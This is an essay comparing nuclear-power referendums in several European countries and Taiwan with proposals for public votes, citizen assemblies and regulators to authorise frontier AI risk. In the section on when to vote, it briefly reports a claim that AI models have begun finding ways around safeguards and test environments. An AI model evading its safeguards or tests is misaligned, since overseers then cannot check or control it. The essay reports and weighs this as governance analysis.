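The problem is worst for people who live near a plant. If they are 2 percent of voters and all vote no, the plant is still approved if just over 51 percent of everyone else votes yes. Basel's voters were in this position in 1979 and 1984. A local veto would have protected them, but it would also have let one region block a plant the rest of the country wanted.

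Sweden's search for a waste store avoided some of this difficulty. Kaijser explains in a chapter of Kirchhof's volume that the waste organisation SKB came to rely more on the copper canister and the clay around it, and less on finding the best rock in the country. Many places were then good enough, so SKB could let municipalities refuse. Two municipalities with nuclear plants competed for the store, and SKB promised the loser, Oskarshamn, the factory that will make the canisters. This process comes much closer to consent than a national vote does, although both places already depended on the industry and the people who will live above the waste in a thousand years had no say.

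National referendums also exclude people in neighboring countries whom a reactor might affect. The people of Copenhagen, near Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, had no vote in the 1980 Swedish referendum, while the county around the plant gave the quick phase-out a lower share of its vote than any other county did. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if everyone whom a decision might affect should have a vote, almost nobody can be left out.

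### What experts know and what voters can check

*The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that people look to science for answers when they feel uncertain but also expect a say in public decisions. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered how much weight expertise should carry. His argument also applies to reactors, because decisions about them require both technical knowledge and a judgment about what is worth risking. A physicist knows more than other people about how a reactor core melts, but not about how many cancelled factories or unheated homes a country should accept to avoid the risk of a meltdown.

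The philosopher Jason Brennan objects in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people are entitled to competent decisions from those who hold power over them. He thinks nobody should have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence, or the decision of an ignorant electorate. Researchers who favour direct democracy agree that voters know too little. Gastil (2018), a scholar of public deliberation, says that voters have limited knowledge of what ballot measures would do and are biased in how they process information about them.

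Dahl's supporters can reply that voters need not check the engineering because the regulator does. The dispute over earthquake safety at Beznau supports both sides. The choice of dose limit was partly a question of values, but the regulator had also failed to demand a required proof. No ordinary voter could have discovered that failure, and it took residents years in court to show it.

Voters can also take their cue from someone who knows more. In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia studied five insurance measures on the 1988 California ballot. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters. Similarly, an Austrian in 1978 could discount the plant owner's promise of "absolute" safety. Cues helped less when scientists with no stake in the plant disagreed with each other.

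### Whether a vote ends the argument

Licensing can settle a dispute only among people who accept its rules. Nowotny notes that courts, parliaments and scientific journals have agreed ways to handle disagreement. When opponents reject the rules, she argues, a dispute tends to spread from its original subject to others. Austria's dispute spread from reactor safety to the authority of experts. A licensing officer cannot resolve the objection that someone else should make the decision, but a referendum gives both sides a procedure they may accept.

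Countries that held no referendum dealt with the conflict in other ways. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin compared several in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, written soon after the first votes. West German courts had in effect halted new plants until there was a solution for the waste. The Dutch government kept postponing its decision. France built its plants on schedule because courts, parties and local authorities gave protesters no influence over policy. In a French poll after Three Mile Island, more than three-quarters of respondents thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not be told the truth about it. Even so, 45 percent wanted the programme to continue and 37 percent did not.

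Sweden provides the best evidence that a vote can calm a conflict. Most activists left the People's Campaign after 1980, according to Kaijser, and it became hard to question an expansion that voters had approved. But within a month of the vote, other protesters were blocking the drilling at Kynnefjäll, because the ballot had not settled where the waste would go. In Austria the protest movement won and then faded, but Bayer shows that the parties kept arguing until Chernobyl. A vote seems able to calm a national dispute for some years if it covers what people are fighting about.

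### What a yes or no leaves out

A vote against a reactor leaves its replacement undecided. Austria later built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, close to the unused Zwentendorf reactor. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007) that air pollution from European coal plants causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, though the true figure could be four times higher or lower. Zwentendorf would have produced about 5 terawatt-hours a year, and replacing all of that with average European coal power would cause about 120 deaths a year. Dürnrohr had modern filters, so it probably caused far fewer, but an accident-free reactor would very likely still have done less harm.

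Voters may still prefer a steady harm to a small chance of disaster, and Austria did not have to replace nuclear power with coal. Parliaments could also put the replacement on the ballot. Sweden's ballot papers came close, with proposals on oil, renewable energy and heating, but politicians argued for decades about what the result meant. The replacement may also never be built. Switzerland's energy department, UVEK, complains that objections delay hydroelectric, wind and solar projects for years or even decades.

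When people vote on several questions separately, the winning combination of answers can also be one that few of them chose. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker showed in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998) that it can be the combination with the fewest votes. Switzerland came close to this in 1990, when the nuclear exit was rejected and the moratorium accepted, though perhaps only 7 percent of voters chose both outcomes.

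The moratorium was a reasonable result even though it was few people's first choice. People who wanted an exit presumably preferred a moratorium to no restriction, and people who wanted neither measure presumably preferred a moratorium to an exit. If so, the moratorium alone would have beaten an exit by 53 percent to 47 and no restriction by 54.5 percent to 45.5, making it the best compromise available.

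### Votes held soon after an accident

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when people have strong feelings about a danger, they think about how bad it would be and much less about how likely it is. Italy voted three months after Fukushima, when such feelings were strong.

But an accident is also evidence about risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic pointed out in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people treat an accident in a poorly understood technology as a sign of more to come, and they may be right to. Suppose that before Three Mile Island, someone thought the chance of a core melt was equally likely to be 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as Rasmussen estimated, or ten times higher. The chance of a melt within the first 700 reactor-years is 3.4 percent on the lower estimate and about 30 percent on the higher. After the accident, this person should be about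 90 percent sure that the higher estimate is the better one (30 divided by 33.4).

A large change of mind after an accident can be reasonable, at least if the accident could happen at the plants in question. Years without an accident can also mislead people. Bayer quotes a speech from thirteen months before Chernobyl in which the Socialist deputy Franz Köck cited the clean record of plants abroad and asked Austria's parliament why anyone was still discussing safety.

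A waiting period after an accident would give voters time to calm down and still let them consider the evidence. Switzerland has one in practice, because an initiative takes years to reach the ballot. The Greens' proposal after Fukushima came to a vote more than five years later and lost, though voters banned new plants the following spring. A government that can choose the date may delay the vote until public opinion is more favorable, as Berlusconi tried to do.

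### Citizen panels

Oregon has tried to inform voters better before they decide. Under its Citizens' Initiative Review, which the state legislature authorised, about two dozen voters chosen to represent the electorate spend five days on one ballot measure. They hear both sides, question witnesses and write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet for every registered voter.

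In *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues tested one of the first statements. In an online experiment, reading it changed what people knew, how they weighed competing values and how they meant to vote. A telephone survey of voters gave some support to these findings, but its results were mixed. For the 2012 election, Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2014) found in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* that about two-thirds of those who read the statements thought them helpful. According to the Democracy Fund's summary of the evaluation, another experiment found substantial gains in knowledge on a ten-question test about Measure 85, which concerned corporate tax refunds and school funding. The summary also calls the panels "not a panacea".

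The experiments are good evidence that the statements inform the people who read them. They are weaker evidence about the whole electorate, because in a real election people must first find and read the statement. Nearly half of Oregon's voters knew about the statements in the autumn of 2012, according to the civic research centre CIRCLE. If two-thirds of those who knew about them found them helpful, then at most a third of all voters did.

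A panel of 24 is also too small to show what the public would think after studying the question. If the electorate were evenly divided, chance could easily produce a 16 to 8 split on the panel. The panel's reasons are therefore more useful to voters than its vote count. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, proposes that people with little time should take their cue from such a panel instead of a party, since its members resemble them and have studied the question.

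A panel of two dozen people could have helped in several of the nuclear votes. A Swiss panel given the text of the February 1979 initiative would probably have noticed that the government's booklet misquoted it. An Austrian panel in 1978 could have asked the health ministry whether the Zwentendorf plant had its operating licence, then printed the answer.

Five days would not have been enough to find the missing proof of earthquake safety at Beznau. For complex subjects, Dahl suggested a larger group of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens, who would study one question for up to a year with the help of experts. Such a group could hire its own engineers and ask the regulator which proofs it had not yet seen.

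## Could a direct vote authorise frontier AI risk?

No country or American state appears to have held a binding vote on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scholars and campaigners have proposed such votes. Americans have voted dozens of times on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

### Calls for public consent

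In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The signatories range from Prince Harry to the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

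The two conditions roughly match the division between a safety finding and a judgment of acceptability. Even if scientists agreed that a system was safe, the public would still have to accept it. But the statement does not define buy-in, and a poll, an election and a referendum could each produce a different result. Taiwan's cabinet left itself similar freedom to interpret its condition when it required "social consensus" for nuclear power.

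In *Written Evidence by Dr Virág Blazsek (AIFS0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee studying AI in finance, Blazsek (2025) proposed a national referendum on "the fundamental questions of AI". Blazsek argues that a country should settle these questions before regulating, because different answers lead to fundamentally different regulation. But a philosophical answer is hard to turn into law. Italy's governments drew three different conclusions from the 1987 vote, even though that ballot named exact clauses.

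Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would go through the ordinary legislative process, without a popular vote.

Two months later, the heads of AI companies disagreed in public about how much people should let AI decide. Axios reported on 25 November that many people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Leaders at OpenAI and Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Newsweek reported that Axios stood by its story. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*,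 wrote that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) asked Amodei whether any public would allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, if a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum" decided. Amodei had written in September that society must have a say in how people use AI. Lovely replied that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build it. According to *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026), Amodei acknowledged on *60 Minutes* that "no one" had elected him.

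Lovely is right that people can have a say in how they use a technology without having a say in whether it should exist. Austrians got their vote only after the reactor was finished. Lovely's prediction that no public would agree to AI that replaces human labour is less certain, because voters in Sweden, Taiwan and Kazakhstan accepted reactors even though many of them had doubts about their safety.

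Polls give Lovely some support. AP-NORC found in October 2026 that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another poll from that month, in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But when the statement came out, Transformer reported that only 30 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed. People can oppose what companies are doing now without wanting a permanent ban, so these figures do not predict how a referendum would go. In 2016 most Swiss voters wanted to leave nuclear power, but they rejected a timetable for doing so.

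### California's withdrawn initiatives

California has come closest to a public vote on AI rules. Citizens there can put a proposed state law on the ballot by collecting signatures from 546,651 registered voters within 180 days, according to the California Secretary of State. By December 2025, people had filed five initiatives on AI. Californians could be the first Americans to vote on such measures, according to Ballotpedia News' *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*.

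Two of the initiatives, one from OpenAI and one from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, concerned chatbots and children. The two organisations merged their proposals in January 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, 2026). The joint measure would have required age checks and banned advertising targeted at children. Other groups objected that a company was writing its own rules. In February, Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead, but in March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that was still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully.

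A third initiative, which Alexander Oldham filed on 1 December 2025, dealt with frontier risk. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, it would have created a commission of seven appointed experts to license the capabilities of large AI companies' systems. Each company would have needed a plan for people to monitor its AI and shut it down, and would have had to notify the commission before expanding what the AI could do. If the plan was inadequate, the commission could have limited the expansion.

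Oldham got clearance on 5 February 2026 to collect signatures for the initiative and withdrew it three weeks later. A yes vote would have been binding, but it would have created a regulator without authorising any model.

Most Californian initiatives fail. Of the 2,152 filed since 1911, 401 reached the ballot and 35 percent of those passed, which is about one in fifteen of all those filed (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025, *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*). Europe and Taiwan have held votes on nuclear energy, and Californians rejected an initiative to restrict nuclear plants in 1976. These votes contradict the paper's claim that direct votes have dealt with nuclear energy very rarely, if at all.

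### Forty-one votes on data centres

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40. They passed five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also refused to rezone land for data centres in Wilmington, Ohio, or to allow them in an area of Boulder City, Nevada. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes earlier in the year. Three more local votes are due in December.

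Nine of the 41 data centre measures were non-binding, and most of the others had direct legal effect. But voters were judging the data centres themselves. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in Florida says people brought up their utility bills almost every time. Some voters may also have feared the AI itself, but they weren't asked about it on the ballot.

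The results overstate opposition in the country as a whole. According to a September count in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), residents had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by petition, so the votes took place mostly where opponents had already organised. In Ohio, supporters of a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures. Still, 71 percent of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

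The measure in Grove City, Ohio, resembles the local consent requirement that Swiss voters narrowly rejected in 1979. As Bonatesta describes it, voters must approve any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. Such a rule protects residents from local nuisances such as noise, but it does little about the risk from an AI model, because a company can train the same model in another town.

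### Panels of citizens

Other proposals would give all or part of the decision to randomly chosen citizens. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for this. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly independent of AI companies and governments.

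Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. They all prefer the stag, and one leaves to chase a hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay. Similarly, a company or country might slow down if it believed its rivals would too. Landemore and Tang think this requires inspection and a witness all sides trust, and they want the assembly to be that witness. The argument fails for any company or government that would rather win the race than share a slowdown.

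*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a narrower plan. A council of 100 representative Americans would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. Anthropic tried something similar with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project when it asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. As Lovely points out, the company alone decided what to do with their answers.

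The table shows which of these efforts could bind anyone and which concerned the risk from AI models.

| Proposal or vote | What happened | Binding? | About the risk from AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | 71,390 signatures by July 2026 | No | Yes |
| UK referendum on AI, proposed 2025 | Evidence to a committee | No vote held | Partly |
| California measure on children and chatbots | OpenAI dropped it, February 2026 | Would have been | Only harm to children |
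| California AI Safety Commission | Proponent withdrew it, February 2026 | Would have been | Yes, by creating a regulator |
| Data-centre votes, 3 November 2026 | 40 of 41 favoured limits | All but nine | No |
| Public input on Claude's constitution | About 1,000 Americans took part | No | Model behaviour, not whether to build |
| Global citizens' assembly, proposed 2026 | Not held | Undecided | Yes |

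### What there would be to vote on

Austrians voted on a single reactor, which stayed the same throughout the campaign. AI models change faster than most countries can organise a vote. The Swiss parliament approved lifting the nuclear ban in June 2026, and the vote will be held eight months later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. On the Swiss timetable, a vote on Astra would be held in May 2027. Even the four months that Austria took between parliament's decision and the vote in 1978 would have been too long.

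A model's risk also depends on what people connect it to. The same model is more dangerous if it can send email and control other computers than if it can only answer questions, and its developer can add these abilities after release. A ballot would therefore need to specify the permitted uses as well as the model, or cover a whole class of models.

Choosing when to vote is also harder for an AI model than for a reactor. An unfuelled reactor cannot melt down, so a country can finish the building and then decide whether to start it. A model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. Landemore and Tang note that models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. A vote before training would avoid this problem, but nobody could yet test the model. Swiss voters would be in a similar position under the 2003 act, since they would vote on a plant's general licence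 before anyone had to choose a reactor.

### Who would check the models

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators lasting access to their systems, similar to what employees have. Landemore and Tang object that the companies would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves. Italy's nuclear regulator had a milder version of this problem in 1987, when it belonged to an agency that also developed reactors.

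The evaluators could report what they found, but unlike a safety regulator, they could not refuse a licence. Their findings might also soon be out of date, because testing one model provides little evidence about a more capable successor, which the company is probably already building.

No one has a good method for calculating the risk either. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and others think it is far lower. These figures are opinions and aren't based on the kind of failure rates and event trees that Rasmussen's team used for reactors. The US government also relied on opinion in 1957, when it polled experts about reactor accidents, but those experts thought a disaster was very unlikely. The Swiss limit for new reactors allows a core-melt risk of about 0.06 percent over 60 years, so even a 1 percent chance of a much worse disaster would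 far exceed what nuclear regulators accept.

### Voting on behalf of other people

Copenhagen's residents had no vote on the Swedish reactors 20 kilometres away. Almost everyone in the world could be in the same position with frontier AI, because an attack aided by a model, or a loss of control over one, could harm people far from the company that built it. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous yes vote in the United States would not show that the other 96 percent accepted the risk.

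A no vote has a similar weakness. Austria's no vote removed the risk from the Zwentendorf reactor, but a vote against frontier AI today would only keep it out of Austria's own laboratories. Austrians would still be exposed to models from the United States and China. Only those two countries could greatly reduce the risk by themselves, and neither has ever held a national referendum. The US constitution doesn't provide for one.

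That is an argument for international agreement, and a national vote could help bring it about. A government whose voters had demanded limits might find it easier to offer them in negotiations. But a rival may see the vote as a chance to get ahead. A global assembly would avoid having one nation decide for the rest, but no government would have to obey it. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore recommends combining such an assembly with local referendums, then concedes there may not be enough time.

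### Taking back a yes

Voters who approve a reactor can later decide to close it. Closure is expensive and leaves waste behind, but the reactor stops producing power and its fuel gradually cools. How fully voters could reverse their approval of an AI model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

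If the developer keeps the weights secret and runs the model on its own computers, it can still switch the model off later, although businesses and public services may depend on it by then and would resist. Similar resistance from Swedish industry and unions defeated the reactor closures planned for the 1990s.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to computers worldwide and remove the safeguards with further training. A later vote could make the model illegal but couldn't recall the copies. Theft of secret weights would have much the same effect. A vote to allow publication should face a higher bar than a vote to delay it, because only the delay can be reversed. The Swiss double majority would be one such bar.

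### Asking a chatbot about AI

Some voters would ask an AI model how to vote on AI, and even a small share of wrong answers could matter in a close vote. Hypothetically, if a fifth of voters each asked a chatbot one question about the ballot and a tenth of the answers were wrong, 2 percent of voters would get a wrong answer. The two sides in the Zwentendorf vote were less than one percentage point apart. The errors would largely cancel out if they favoured neither side, but nobody could count on that.

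A vote on AI would also involve a new conflict of interest. Austrians could discount what the plant's owner told them because they knew who was speaking. A voter who asks a chatbot about AI regulation is using the product of a company that could gain or lose a great deal from the result, and would have no easy way to detect a slight bias in the answers.

The political scientist David Altman worries more broadly in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI could destabilise direct votes by drafting initiatives, gathering signatures and persuading voters. His remedies include independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest. A printed statement from a citizens' panel, like Oregon's, would be a simpler safeguard and would reach people who do not use AI.

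### A vote on each model

This design comes closest to the Zwentendorf referendum. Voters would have the test results for the particular system they were judging, and a company that lost would have to keep it off the market. The delay could be an advantage for people who think AI is moving too fast. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* similarly suggests that citizens' assemblies may slow things down enough for a decision to be both legitimate and safe.

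The main objection, apart from speed, is that voting on each model separately hides the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies each release four models a year and that every model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A voter might reasonably accept the risk from each model. But after three years there would be 60 models, and nobody would have voted on the combined risk of about 6 percent that at least one would cause a disaster.

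Twenty votes a year would also exhaust voters. In Taiwan, turnout fell below 30 percent when a referendum followed a major recall election by less than a month. A small and unrepresentative group would probably decide on most models. Companies could also still use a new model internally before the vote, so the public would bear part of the risk anyway.

### A vote on a legal risk threshold

Voters could instead decide how much risk the law should allow and leave experts, who can estimate the risk, to determine which models stay within the limit. The limit would also apply to future models, so it would not need a new vote every few months. In the Beznau dispute, the Swiss government had set the radiation limits without a referendum, although whether the plant stayed open could depend on them.

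For AI, however, nobody can yet tell whether a model meets such a limit. Engineers could calculate the dose at Beznau, and all sides accepted the result. If voters limited the chance of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 a year, a company could calculate that its model met the limit, a critic could calculate that it didn't, and no test would show who was right. The Lewis group found that even estimates of reactor risk were very uncertain.

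A limit on something measurable would be easier to enforce. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and a law could similarly limit the computing power that companies use to train a model. But voters would then be deciding about computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. A company that trained its models more efficiently could build a more dangerous one while staying within the limit.

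The limit would need revision as knowledge improved, and a popular vote can make that difficult. A critic of OpenAI's California measure told LAist that any later change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, even if new dangers appeared within a year or two. A limit that voters approve should come with an expiry date or a simple way for parliament to tighten it.

### Consent that depends on a safety finding

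Taiwan's 2025 referendum asked voters whether a reactor should restart if the regulator approved it. A country could likewise ask whether companies may release frontier models that a public authority has found safe enough. Voters would not have to judge the tests, and the authority could not treat its own finding as proof that the public accepted the risk. One vote could also cover many models, as long as each passed. This design fits the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence better than the other three do.

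A vote that leaves safety approval to a regulator needs a regulator that deserves the trust. No American authority licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, and evaluators that the companies bring in are a weak substitute. If a strict regulator could not establish that any model was safe enough, a yes vote might never take effect, which would be acceptable if companies waited for approval. The greater danger is that a government eager for the benefits would set up a weak regulator after the vote and then treat every approval as the will of the people.

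Taiwanese voters had to decide before the rules for the review were final. A vote on AI could avoid this if the tests and pass marks were written into the law, or at least published before polling day. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests another safeguard, in which an assembly sets limits in advance within which officials may act quickly, and later reviews whether institutions acted legitimately. If the regulator approved a model outside those limits, voters' consent could lapse until a new vote.

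Even then, people would be agreeing to unread findings about models they could not foresee. Having the authorisation expire after a year or two would reduce this problem without requiring a vote on every release.

### A popular veto over an AI law

The fourth design is the Swiss optional referendum, in which a petition forces a vote on a frontier AI law that parliament has passed. The vote has a clear object, the text of the law. Legislators would have time to hear experts and negotiate the details, and matters that few people oppose would not go to a vote. The law could also cover models that companies release after the vote. This design needs the fewest new institutions, at least where the procedure already exists.

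The effect of a direct vote depends on what happens if voters say no. The Zwentendorf reactor could not start without legal permission, so it stayed shut when Austrians rejected the law authorising it. AI companies generally need no permission to train a model, so if voters rejected a law restricting them, the companies could carry on as before and the public would go without the law's protection. Klaus and colleagues observe that Californians who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no and keep things as they are. That habit favours caution when a reactor needs approval to start, but would favour the companies in a vote on restricting AI.

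A company that disliked a new law could also pay to collect signatures to force a referendum on it, then release more models in the months before the vote. In Switzerland, a challenged law usually does not take effect unless voters approve it. Parliament could let urgent safety rules apply in the meantime, but companies would still have a strong reason to force a vote.

The veto works much better if a ban comes first. The Swiss can stop new reactors in February 2027 because new reactors are already illegal and parliament is asking to permit them. An AI law could likewise prohibit models above a certain capability and require a referendum on any later act lifting the ban. A no vote would then leave the ban in force, and a yes vote could set up the regulator and the conditions for each licence. A yes vote would authorise the risk only for the people of that country, and while the ban was in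 force, a rival country could build the prohibited models.
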